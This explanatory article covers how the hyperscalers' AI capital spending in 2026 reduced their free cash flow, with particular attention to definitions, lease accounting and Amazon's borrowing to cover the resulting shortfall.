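# How AI capital spending in 2026 cut the free cash flow of the largest cloud companies

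## What free cash flow measures and how capital spending reduces it

A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale. The term usually covers Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram). Most of them sell cloud computing, which means renting out computing power to other businesses over the internet, while Meta runs its data centers mainly for its own services. All five have been spending more and more on chips and buildings for artificial intelligence, and in February 2026 all but Oracle set out plans to spend a combined total of about $650 billion within the year. This spending quickly reduces free cash flow, which is roughly the cash a business has left after paying for its buildings and equipment.

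### The formula and its variants

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in over a period, before the company buys any long-lived assets. Capital expenditure, or capex, is cash spent on those assets: land, buildings, servers, chips. The formula is then a single subtraction:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, reported operating cash flow of $164.7 billion and capital spending of $91.4 billion for 2025, which leaves free cash flow of $73.3 billion.

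American accounting rules do not define free cash flow, and companies may calculate it differently. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, allow the measure in official filings but warn that it has no uniform definition, according to guidance reproduced by PwC. The adjustments that companies made to the figure included 45 for changes in working capital and 30 related to mergers and acquisitions, according to a count by National Law Review.

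A modest change in how free cash flow is calculated can make a large difference to the result. For 2025, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $139.5 billion and purchases of property and equipment of $131.8 billion. Subtracting the purchases from operating cash flow gives $7.7 billion. Amazon reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion because it first reduces its purchases by the $3.5 billion it received from selling property and equipment and from incentives.

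| Amazon, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 115.9 | 139.5 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | 83.0 | 131.8 |
| Cash left on the plain formula | 32.9 | 7.7 |
| Proceeds from sales and incentives | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Free cash flow as Amazon defines it | 38.2 | 11.2 |

Both versions appear in the press, usually without a label. *Amazon’s $200 Billion AI Spending Shocker Has Wall Street Asking One Question* (Chussler, 2026) used the gross figure, which put free cash flow at $7.7 billion and capex at 94.5% of operating cash flow. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gave Amazon's 2025 capital spending as $128 billion, which is the net figure. The $3.5 billion difference is small compared with the spending, but it is nearly a third of the free cash flow that Amazon reported. For any company whose capex is close to its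 operating cash flow, free cash flow is a small difference between two very large numbers, so minor choices of definition change it a lot.

Amazon reports free cash flow over the trailing twelve months, the sum of the latest four quarters. This makes sense for a retailer because so much of its cash comes in during the holiday quarter, which accounted for $54.5 billion of Amazon's $139.5 billion in operating cash flow in 2025.

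### Why profit can rise while free cash flow falls

Amazon's net income rose from $59.2 billion in 2024 to $77.7 billion in 2025, while its free cash flow fell by $27 billion. Operating cash flow grew by $23.6 billion, but net purchases of property and equipment grew by $50.7 billion, and most of that extra spending had not yet been deducted from profit.

Suppose a company buys servers for $60 billion and expects them to last six years. It pays the $60 billion at or near the time of purchase, but its accountants spread the cost over six years as depreciation, a yearly charge of $10 billion against profit. In the first year, the purchase lowers free cash flow by $60 billion and pre-tax profit by only $10 billion. In each of the next five years, it lowers pre-tax profit by another $10 billion and doesn't affect free cash flow. Depreciation doesn't reduce operating cash flow because it isn't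 a cash payment, so accountants add it back to net income when they calculate operating cash flow. Amazon added back $65.8 billion in 2025 for depreciation and similar charges. The cost of the servers therefore reduces free cash flow only through capex.

If the company buys another $60 billion of servers every year, depreciation rises from $10 billion in the first year to $20 billion in the second, and matches cash spending only in the sixth. By then the company has spent $360 billion and charged $210 billion of it against profit. So when spending jumps to a new level and stays there, free cash flow falls by the full increase in the first year, while the depreciation charged against profit keeps rising for several more years. If spending keeps growing, as it has at the hyperscalers, depreciation stays below cash spending for as long as the growth lasts.

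Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capex in 2025 but booked only $21.1 billion of depreciation. That depreciation was up 38% from $15.3 billion the year before, and Ashkenazi told analysts to expect it to grow faster in 2026. How soon depreciation catches up with capex depends partly on what a company buys. About 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers, and the rest on data centers and networking equipment. Buildings last much longer than servers, so their cost is deducted from profit over more years.

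Profit therefore makes a company look better than it is in the early years of a building program. Free cash flow makes it look worse, because it subtracts the full price of an asset from one year's income, even though the asset may earn money for six or twenty-five years. A low or negative figure is not in itself a sign of failure, but the company has to find the cash somewhere until the new equipment earns enough to cover its cost. Neither measure can show in advance whether the equipment will earn that much.

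Gains on investments further widen the gap between net income and free cash flow. When a company's stake in another business rises in value, accounting rules often require it to book the increase as income, even though it has received no cash. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in the AI developer Anthropic, while its free cash flow over the trailing twelve months dropped to $1.2 billion. Such gains can also make later net income look weaker by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, but its net income fell by 2.4%. According to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), the company attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion of Anthropic gains it had booked in the same quarter of 2025. Operating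 cash flow excludes these gains, so they do not distort free cash flow in either direction.

### Leases, unpaid bills and fiscal years

A company can also lease a data center instead of buying it. Under an operating lease, it pays rent, which lowers operating cash flow over the term. A finance lease is closer to a purchase on credit. The company's principal repayments appear in the financing section of the cash flow statement, so they don't reduce free cash flow when it is calculated as operating cash flow minus capital spending.

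Meta also deducts the principal it repays on finance leases. For 2025, Meta (2026) subtracted $69.7 billion of property and equipment purchases and $2.5 billion of these repayments from operating cash flow of $115.8 billion, leaving free cash flow of $43.6 billion. Meta reasons that the two items together represent the property and equipment it needs, however it procures them. Without the second deduction, its free cash flow would be $46.1 billion. Amazon doesn't deduct these repayments; doing so would reduce its free cash flow from $11.2 billion to $9.6 billion.

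Even Meta's stricter method counts lease payments only as they fall due. In 2025 Amazon took on $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases and $2.9 billion of property and equipment under finance leases, and it can have paid little of that in cash during the year. A company that signs a lease does not record it as a liability on its balance sheet until the lease begins. The balance sheet may also leave out guarantees that a tenant gives to a building's owner, which Meta has used.

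The capex figure Microsoft announces each quarter includes the full value of new finance leases, but Microsoft subtracts only the cash it paid when calculating free cash flow. For the quarter to September 2025, it announced capex of $34.9 billion and cash payments of $19.4 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the difference was mainly due to finance leases, which came to $11.1 billion, and goods that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for. In the following quarter, finance leases fell to $6.7 billion, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*, while MarketBeat, a financial news site, reported capex of $37.5 billion and free cash flow of $5.9 billion. The table also includes the quarter to June 2026, using figures from Microsoft's July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). The cash payment for the December quarter is operating cash flow minus free cash flow.

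| Microsoft, $ billion | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex including finance leases | 34.9 | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Finance leases | 11.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | 19.4 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| Operating cash flow | 45.1 | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| Free cash flow | 25.7 | 5.9 | 19.6 |

Between the first two of these quarters, announced capex rose by $2.6 billion, but cash payments rose by $10.5 billion. The rise in cash payments accounts for somewhat more than half of the drop in free cash flow, and weaker operating cash flow accounts for the rest. The choice of capex measure can even turn a surplus into a shortfall. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, by Murugaboopathy and Dogra of Reuters, sets Microsoft's operating cash flow of $35.8 billion for the December quarter beside its $37.5 billion of capex including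 finance leases. Subtracting the second from the first gives a shortfall of $1.7 billion, but Microsoft reported a surplus of $5.9 billion because free cash flow subtracts only cash capex. Capex including leases is the better guide to how much building and equipment Microsoft took on, while cash capex shows how much money it paid out.

An accounting estimate can also change the total. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the useful life it assumes for data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. One of the tests in US rules classifies a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's life, so a 15-year lease that met this test before the change may now be an operating lease, which Microsoft does not count as capex. Because of the change, Hood told analysts to expect capex of about $175 billion for calendar 2026, and said the company's investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Comparing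 Microsoft's capex before and after July 2026 will therefore understate the growth in what it is building.

Late payment has a similar but temporary effect on the cash figures. The value of property and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $10.2 billion during 2025. If Amazon had paid that amount within the year, its free cash flow would have been about $1.0 billion instead of $11.2 billion. Ashkenazi warned Alphabet's investors that the timing of cash payments makes reported capex vary.

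Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report by calendar year, but Microsoft's fiscal 2026 began in July 2025, and Oracle's fiscal year ends in May. A total for "2026" that adds up fiscal years therefore mixes periods several months apart, which matters a good deal when spending is growing this fast. These totals also include spending on things other than AI. As Murugaboopathy and Dogra point out, the companies do not consistently disclose their AI spending separately, and Amazon's capex also covers robots and satellites.

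### What the cash had paid for

Before the AI buildout, these companies could add customers without adding much equipment, and they accumulated cash. AJ Bell's *Are big technology firms spending too freely?* reports that Microsoft's free cash flow grew from $25 billion in 2016 to $56 billion in 2021 and paid for roughly $100 billion of share buybacks. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose from around 12% of revenue in 2021 to around a third by 2026.

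In 2025, Meta still spent $26.3 billion on buybacks and $5.3 billion on dividends, which left $12.0 billion of its free cash flow. But it also paid $18.4 billion in taxes related to employees' stock awards, which are not deducted in calculating free cash flow. Under the regulator's guidance, quoted in Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, companies should not imply that free cash flow is cash they can spend as they like, and Meta includes the same caution with its own figure.

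By one count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of about $163 billion in 2025. Dividends and buybacks took more than four fifths of it, leaving about $28 billion before the spending of 2026 began. This count must use a stricter definition of free cash flow than the companies do, because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon alone reported $128.1 billion, and Microsoft's July to December figure brings the total to $159.7 billion, with its first six months of the year still to add. The stricter count probably also deducts assets acquired under finance leases. By the companies' own definitions, more than $28 billion was left after dividends and buybacks.

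## The February 2026 spending plans and the warnings about cash

The cash left over from 2025 was small compared with what the companies planned to spend next. Between January 28 and February 5, 2026, all four reported results for the December quarter, and three of them publicly forecast their capital spending for 2026. Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. That range includes the finance lease principal that Meta deducts from its free cash flow. Alphabet then forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, about double its 2025 spending. A day later, Amazon forecast about $200 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. That was $50 billion more than investors expected, according to *Big Tech’s ‘breathtaking’ $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. In July, Amazon raised its forecast to $220 billion because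 memory had become more expensive, Fortune (2026) reported.

Microsoft gave no figure for the year, so outsiders had to estimate it. The company had said only that capex would grow faster in the fiscal year to June 2026 than in the year before, when it rose 45% to $65 billion, according to an article in The Information, a technology news site, quoted in Parekh's *AI*. Microsoft's capex for the December quarter was $37.5 billion, or $150 billion a year at that rate, and Richter's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* used $145 billion to $150 billion. *Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft set for US$650 bil capex this year* (Day and Bang, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of almost $105 billion, but it covers the fiscal year to June, half of which fell in 2025, and probably leaves out finance leases.

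### Why the totals differ

The three forecasts add up to between $490 billion and $520 billion. The published totals differ mainly in how much they add for Microsoft and whether they include Oracle.

*Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the upper ends of the companies' ranges and gives a total of a little over $630 billion. That leaves about $110 billion for Microsoft, which probably comes from the fiscal-year estimate. The $650 billion total in Day and Bang's Bloomberg article leaves $130 billion for Microsoft, and the Financial Times's $660 billion leaves $140 billion. JPMorgan's total was $645 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *After the big AI investments* (2026), which also leaves $140 billion for Microsoft if the bank used the midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges.

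CNBC's *Tech AI spending approaches $700 billion in 2026, cash taking big hit* (2026) put spending by the same four companies at close to $700 billion. That total is hard to reproduce because it would require Microsoft to spend about $180 billion. Other totals of that size also count Oracle, for which Richter adds $42 billion. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put spending by the five companies at $660 billion to $690 billion.

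The totals also include spending on Amazon's delivery network, as GeekWire pointed out, although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that most of the money would go to the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A combined total also doesn't show which companies are short of cash. Amazon can't draw on Microsoft's surplus, so the warnings have to be checked one company at a time.

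### The forecasts of a shortfall

A Financial Times analysis gave the fullest account of the problem. The Australian Financial Review published it on February 9 as *Alphabet, Amazon, Meta Shock Investors with AI Spending Plans* (Bradshaw, 2026). That version opens with the prediction that Big Tech companies would have to raise tens of billions of dollars during the year. A longer version, Deep News' *Tech Giants' AI Investments Surge to $1 Trillion*, compares the capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta with the operating cash flow that analysts expected. The table uses those figures for the three companies and The Information's estimates for Microsoft, where capex of $103 billion and free cash flow of $66 billion imply operating cash flow of $169 billion. The last column shows how much operating cash flow had to grow from the previous year to match capex.

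| $ billion | Expected operating cash flow | Capex | Left over | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | about 180 | about 200 | −20 | 43% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 195 | 175 to 185 | 10 to 20 | 6% to 12% |
| Meta, 2026 | about 130 | 115 to 135 | −5 to 15 | 0% to 17% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | 169 | 103 | 66 | none |

News outlets named different sources for the Amazon estimate. The Financial Times attributed its $180 billion figure to S&P Capital IQ, while The Information attributed its $178 billion figure to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Capital IQ is a data service of S&P Global Market Intelligence, so the $180 billion is almost certainly the $178 billion rounded. According to the passage in Parekh, outside analysts made the estimates and S&P supplied the figure. Wallstreetcn wrongly credited it to S&P's own analysts. S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies' debt,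 was not involved.

With $180 billion in expected operating cash flow and $200 billion in planned capital spending, Amazon would be about $20 billion short. Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast a deficit of about $17 billion, and Bank of America's forecast $28 billion. The difference is only about 6% of Amazon's expected operating cash flow. A Zacks article on Finviz, a stock-market site, relied on the same two banks. S&P's average may well include both banks' estimates, so the agreement among these articles is weaker evidence than it looks.

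All of these forecasts also assumed a very good year for Amazon. Operating cash flow of $180 billion would be 29% more than in 2025, when it grew 20%. Another year of 20% growth would produce $167 billion and leave the company $33 billion short.

Alphabet was in less danger of a deficit. Analysts expected its operating cash flow to grow by 18%, more than the 12% needed to cover the top of its capex range. That would leave free cash flow of $10 billion to $20 billion, down from $73.3 billion in 2025. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* gives a projected drop of roughly 90%, which would leave about $7 billion. Alphabet was paying dividends of $2.5 billion a quarter, which would use up $10 billion of free cash flow in a year. It had also spent $5.5 billion on buybacks in the December quarter.

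If Meta spent $125 billion, the middle of its planned range, it would have about $5 billion left, roughly the cost of its dividend. At the top of the range, it would run a $5 billion deficit. Dividends and the taxes Meta pays on employees' stock awards, if they also stayed at their 2025 levels, would widen that deficit to about $29 billion before any share buybacks.

Only Microsoft had plenty of cash to spare. It had paid $24 billion in dividends in its previous fiscal year and then raised the dividend by 10%. The higher dividend would still leave about $40 billion of the $66 billion. Analysts at BNP Paribas also saw Microsoft holding up better, "at least for now" in Deep News' translation, while free cash flow at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta slid towards negative territory.

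CNBC reported that the four companies' combined free cash flow had already dropped from $237 billion in 2024 to $200 billion in 2025. *Big Tech approaches 'red flag' moment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Julian Emanuel and his colleagues at Evercore ISI, an investment bank, treated further falls as warning signals for share prices. They had already raised a "yellow flag" because the free cash flow they expected over the next twelve months had fallen below its 2022 low. They would raise a "red flag" if the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow turned negative. On the figures in the table, the group would still have about $51 billion left over at the upper ends of the capex ranges, but without Microsoft the other three would be $15 billion short.

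By late February, analysts' average forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2026 had reached $667 billion, according to Cingari (2026), in *AI Overdrive*. Goldman Sachs analysts put that at about 92% of operating cash flow, a higher share than during the dot-com boom. The ratio implies operating cash flow of about $725 billion. Richter counts $575 billion for the five companies in 2025, a sum that mixes fiscal and calendar years, so the forecast seems to have required operating cash flow to grow by around a quarter. If it had stayed at $575 billion, capex would have exceeded it by $92 billion.

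### Three ways to find the money

According to the Financial Times analysis, executives had three choices: pay shareholders less, draw down cash reserves, or raise money by selling bonds or shares. All three would let the companies keep spending as planned. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, explained in Day and Bang's article that the companies saw AI computing as a market in which the winner takes most or all of the business, "and none of them is willing to lose".

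Cutting buybacks is the easiest of these, because a company can stop without breaking a promise. A buyback reduces the number of shares, so each remaining share has a claim on more of the profit. When buybacks stop, shareholders no longer get that gain, and the stock loses a large regular buyer. The cuts had begun before February. By Richter's count, the five companies bought back $12.6 billion of their shares in the December quarter, the least since early 2018, and Meta bought none. Goldman's analysts found that buybacks took 16% of hyperscalers' cash flow, down from 43% at the start of 2023.

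Cutting dividends would be more awkward than cutting buybacks. Alphabet and Meta had only begun paying dividends in 2024, and The Information noted that the payments had made their shares more attractive to investors. Amazon had not bought back shares since 2022 and had never paid a dividend, so it would have to cover its deficit from reserves or with money from investors.

The companies had large reserves. Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025 and Meta held $81.6 billion, while The Information reported $123 billion for Amazon. A $20 billion deficit would use up about a sixth of Amazon's reserves, and shareholders would lose the interest on that money and some protection against a bad year. Amazon was also in talks to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which could draw on the same reserves.

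Borrowing lets a company keep its reserves and its payouts, but it must pay interest before shareholders get anything. The most highly rated companies had ample room to borrow. S&P had said in November 2025 that Alphabet's debt, net of its cash, could rise above $200 billion before a downgrade from AA+ became likely, and at the end of 2025 Alphabet had more cash than debt. JPMorgan expected technology and media companies to sell at least $337 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026. Sales that large can make borrowing more expensive for everyone. Analysts at TD Securities noted that the extra yield investors demanded on investment-grade bonds had recently risen in anticipation of these sales.

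A company pays no interest on new shares and never has to repay them, but selling them dilutes the existing owners. If a company worth $2 trillion sold $20 billion of new shares, its existing shareholders would own 99% of the business. They would gain only if the new data centers earned enough to make up for the other 1%. Richter thought the four stronger companies would sell shares only after stopping buybacks, since it makes little sense to do both at once. Oracle had already announced a $20 billion share sale.

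Amazon indicated in a filing on February 6 that it might raise debt or equity, but it did not give an amount or a date. Its shares closed down 5.6% that day.

### Replies to the warnings

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft were already on course to lose a combined $900 billion in market value after their results, The Irish Times reported. Worry about cash can explain only part of this. Microsoft fell the most, by 18%, although it had the most cash to spare. Its cloud revenue had grown slightly more slowly than investors expected, and it had just disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion in future cloud contracts. New AI coding tools were also pushing down software shares at the time. Meta's shares rose 10% after it forecast far higher capex, because it could show that AI was improving its advertising. They lost that gain only in the wider sell-off.

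The companies mainly answered that they had more customers than they could serve. "As fast as we install this AI capacity, we are monetizing it," Jassy told analysts, according to GeekWire. AWS revenue had grown 24% in the quarter, its fastest growth in more than three years. Alphabet's backlog of signed cloud business had grown 55% in three months to $240 billion. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected to be short of computing capacity all year and said that the capacity available in 2026 depended on what Alphabet had spent in earlier years. By the same reasoning, much of the 2026 spending would bring in revenue only later, so a company could easily have strong demand and a cash shortfall at the same time.

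The value of a backlog also depends on whether the customers can pay. OpenAI was still losing money, and it had committed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle in addition to its purchases from Microsoft. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Angelo that if the companies built too much, others, including governments, would buy the excess. He may be right, but he did not say what they would pay, and that would determine whether shareholders got their money back.

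Luria agreed that the companies were building in response to demand but still thought shareholders had a fair complaint, which Luria paraphrased as "you're investing all our money". Shareholders may receive no cash for several years, even if a company's prospects are excellent.

Others pointed to the companies' finances. Persson, of the asset manager Nuveen, was a technology analyst during the dot-com boom. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he recalled most of that era's borrowers having no free cash flow and some having no revenue. Even a badly misjudged investment would not threaten the solvency of a company like Alphabet or Microsoft. This is a good answer to fears of default, but the February warnings were mostly about what shareholders would have to give up, such as share buybacks, which even a solvent company can stop.

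The strength of the balance sheets depends on what one counts. AJ Bell said the hyperscalers had a combined $300 billion of net cash, while Evercore's analysts said they now held more debt than cash. AJ Bell's figure looks too high. By Richter's count, the four largest had about $430 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Alphabet and Meta alone owed $105 billion in long-term debt. For AJ Bell's figure to be right, Amazon and Microsoft together could owe only $25 billion, but Amazon had sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025 alone. Evercore's view is plausible if one includes Oracle, which had $131 billion of debt, and the companies' lease obligations. Evercore still considered the companies' borrowing healthy, with debt below the median for large American companies.

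Meta expected its operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the extra spending. Because capital spending reduces operating income only gradually, through depreciation, Meta could meet that forecast and still have no free cash flow. On Alphabet's call, Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein asked whether the company aimed for a particular level of operating income or free cash flow. Ashkenazi, the finance chief, replied that Alphabet considered cash flow when deciding how much to invest and wanted to keep "a very healthy financial position", but did not name a minimum.

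Most analysts kept recommending the shares, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI investments of nearly $700bn squeeze cash flow at tech giants* (2026), so they seem to have accepted a year of weak cash flow. Goldman's analysts expected capex growth to start slowing in the second half of 2026, which would let investors see how low free cash flow would fall. They thought the year's spending could still rise to between $700 billion and $725 billion.

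## Amazon: capital spending larger than operating cash flow

Amazon's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by June, and the shortfall kept growing. By September it was larger than the full-year shortfall that either Morgan Stanley or Bank of America had forecast in February. The table's December, March and June figures come from the second-quarter results that Amazon (2026) published in July, and the September figures come from Amazon's October release. The last row covers only the most recent quarter.

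| Amazon, $ billion, twelve months to | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 139.5 | 148.5 | 161.4 | 168.3 |
| Capex, net of sales and incentives | 128.3 | 147.3 | 169.0 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 11.2 | 1.2 | −7.6 | −42.4 |
| Free cash flow in the latest quarter alone | 16.0 | −17.2 | −7.7 | −33.5 |

Amazon's free cash flow fell even though operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September, because net capex grew 82%. The last row also shows that Amazon had been spending more than it brought in since January. The trailing total was still positive in March only because it included the surplus from the 2025 holiday quarter. The shortfall over the first nine months of 2026 was about $58 billion.

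Delayed payments raised free cash flow for the twelve months to June even more than they had for 2025. Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by $29.3 billion over those twelve months. If Amazon had paid that amount within the period, its free cash flow would have been about −$37 billion instead of −$7.6 billion. Some of the steep drop between June and September therefore probably came from Amazon paying earlier bills. Capex in the third quarter alone was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's October earnings call.

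That brings net capex for the first nine months to about $172 billion. Amazon still expects about $220 billion for the year, which leaves $48 billion for the fourth quarter, 37% less than in the third. Unless its payments slow that sharply, it will spend more than it expects. If it keeps to $220 billion, and fourth-quarter operating cash flow is a fifth higher than a year earlier, Amazon will end 2026 with operating cash flow of about $180 billion and a deficit of about $40 billion. In February, analysts expected the same operating cash flow but half the deficit, because Amazon was then planning to spend $20 billion less.

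### Paying more for the same capacity

On the July call, transcribed in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Jassy said Amazon had raised its spending forecast from about $200 billion to about $220 billion because memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities, had become more expensive. He said that even at $220 billion, Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and he expected the same in 2027. According to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026), Amazon was still on course to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, so the extra money seems to have bought little or nothing beyond what Amazon already planned to build.

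If so, the plan costs 10% more and brings in no more revenue unless customers pay higher prices. Jassy said that servers and networking equipment take a little under three years on average to earn back their cost, and that servers last at least five to six years. Suppose Amazon buys $3 billion of servers that bring in $1 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. It recovers its money after three years and ends up $2 billion ahead. If the same servers cost $3.3 billion, it recovers its money after 3.3 years and its gain falls 15%, to $1.7 billion.

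Returns on servers probably fall by more than that, because memory goes into servers and not into buildings. Servers make up about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. If they made up the same share of Amazon's original $200 billion, an extra $20 billion would raise their cost by a sixth. The servers in the example would then cost $3.5 billion, and the gain would shrink by a quarter.

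Customers may bear some of this. According to the summary Statementdog published with the transcript, Amazon considers cost changes when it prices long contracts, and its new contracts will reflect higher component costs. Amazon is in a good position to insist on this while it has more customers than it can serve. But AWS, its cloud business, already had $496 billion of signed future business at the end of June, and it sells most of its AI capacity on terms of at least five years. Where a contract fixed the price before memory became more expensive, Amazon has to absorb the difference.

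### Borrowing instead of cutting payouts

Alphabet and Meta could save cash by buying back fewer shares, but Amazon had no payouts to cut. It could build less, draw down its reserves, sell investments or raise outside money. Its February filing left open both debt and equity financing, and in the following months it chose debt.

Amazon raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, with $53.4 billion in the first quarter and $13.6 billion in the second. After repayments and other changes, its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $128.9 billion at the end of June. Cash and marketable securities stayed at $123.0 billion, so Amazon went from having $57 billion more in cash and securities than in long-term debt to having $6 billion less. It also had $94.3 billion of long-term lease liabilities.

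Data centers account for less than half of this borrowing. Amazon's free cash flow for the six months was −$24.9 billion. It spent another $39.8 billion on acquisitions and on stakes in private companies, compared with $1.7 billion in the same months of 2025. This spending and the negative free cash flow together come to $64.7 billion, almost exactly what Amazon raised in long-term debt after repayments. Free cash flow leaves out acquisitions and stakes because they are not purchases of property or equipment, so it greatly understates how much outside money Amazon needed in 2026.

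Some of the $39.8 billion probably went to Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the AI developer and promised up to $15 billion more (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Amazon could more easily forgo these investments than abandon a half-finished data center, but they are hard to separate from the building program because Anthropic is one of the main customers for the new capacity.

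Interest on Amazon's debt is still small relative to its operating income. Interest expense rose from $0.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.3 billion a year later, about the same as Amazon earned in interest on its own cash. Operating income that quarter was $27.5 billion, roughly 21 times the interest expense. The interest expense somewhat understates the cost of borrowing, because accountants add part of the interest on money borrowed for construction to the cost of the asset, and that part reduces profit later, as depreciation.

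Amazon's reserves could cover only a few quarters like the third. A shortfall of $33.5 billion equals 27% of the cash and securities it held in June, before any further investments in other companies. To cover the shortfall, Amazon had to borrow again, draw on those reserves, sell assets or issue shares. With interest costs this low, it had little reason to dilute its shareholders by issuing shares.

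### A record profit without the cash

Amazon's net income more than tripled from a year earlier to $62.6 billion in the second quarter, but its free cash flow was −$7.7 billion. In *Amazon postQ*, an S&P Global research note, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) called the size of the profit surprise unusual and attributed it to $53.4 billion of non-operating income. Most of that income came from Amazon's investments in Anthropic.

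Like the first-quarter gain, this non-operating income brought in no cash, and Amazon deferred most of the tax on it. The company recorded $18.2 billion of income tax expense for the second quarter, deferred $17.7 billion of it, and paid $2.7 billion in cash taxes during the quarter. Without the non-operating income, net income would have been about $21 billion at the same average tax rate.

Even the remaining profit was much larger than free cash flow. Amazon spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, before subtracting proceeds from sales and incentives, and recorded $20.0 billion in depreciation and similar charges. The $34.2 billion difference was larger than the company's operating income.

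The rise in Anthropic's value may be real, and Amazon could one day sell part of its stake for cash. Anthropic published a prospectus for a stock market listing in October. Until Amazon sells, it cannot use the gain to pay suppliers, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse some of the gain.

### Jassy's defense of the plan

Management justifies the spending by pointing to the growth of AWS. AWS revenue rose 39% in the third quarter to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and its operating income was $17.8 billion, nearly two thirds of Amazon's total. Its backlog grew from $496 billion to $578 billion in three months. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. D'Innocenzio reported that he told investors customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed new capacity.

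In July he had also explained why strong demand reduces cash flow at first. Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers there and charge customers for them. It buys the servers only a few months before they go into service. After earning back their cost, the servers can produce cash for another two or three years. The building lasts more than 30 years and can hold at least five or six generations of servers, so Amazon does not have to rebuild it for each generation. When Amazon builds many data centers at once, it pays for all of them before most earn anything. Jassy called the result "free cash flow headwinds" and said that AWS had gone through the same thing, more slowly, in the early years of cloud computing.

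This is a sound explanation of how a profitable investment can drain cash for several years. It also shows where Amazon could cut spending if demand weakened. Jassy said the company would not buy servers without customers for them, and it could stop buying them within months. But it would then have buildings it had started two years earlier and could not fill, which would reduce the returns he was promising.

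The growth forecast is ambitious but not far from the present pace. AWS revenue grew 8.9% between the second and third quarters, which compounds to about 41% over a year, but Amazon would have to keep that up through 2028 on a much larger base. If AWS also grows 40% in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $176 billion, and two more years at 40% would bring it to about $344 billion. At its third-quarter operating margin, its yearly operating income before tax would rise by about $65 billion, more than the deficit in the twelve months to September. Rising depreciation would raise operating cash flow further, so AWS could close the gap by itself if capex stopped growing.

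Amazon told investors in October to expect a marked increase in capex in 2027, 鲍 reports. If operating cash flow reaches $180 billion in 2026 and grows another 29% in 2027, as it did in the year to September, it would be about $232 billion. Capex could then rise only about 5% from $220 billion before it exceeded operating cash flow again, and 5% is less than "a marked increase" suggests. Faster AWS growth might lift operating cash flow by more than 29%. Otherwise, Amazon will need outside funding or its reserves for at least another year. Jassy said in July that revenue growth would overtake capex growth "at some point", but didn't name a year.

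In October he told analysts that Amazon could fund the plan, which he called a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity that would permanently change the company's size and free cash flow. His claim is convincing as far as access to money goes, because Amazon has large operating profits and reserves, and lenders provided $67 billion in six months, though more borrowing would add to the pressure on its credit rating. But in 2026 Amazon could not pay for the plan out of the cash its business produced.

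Jassy also believes AWS could bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. From its current annual rate of $184 billion, that would take growth of about 40% a year for five years or about 18% a year for ten. The growth rate would greatly affect Amazon's cash, because capacity built for 40% growth would take much longer to fill at 18%.

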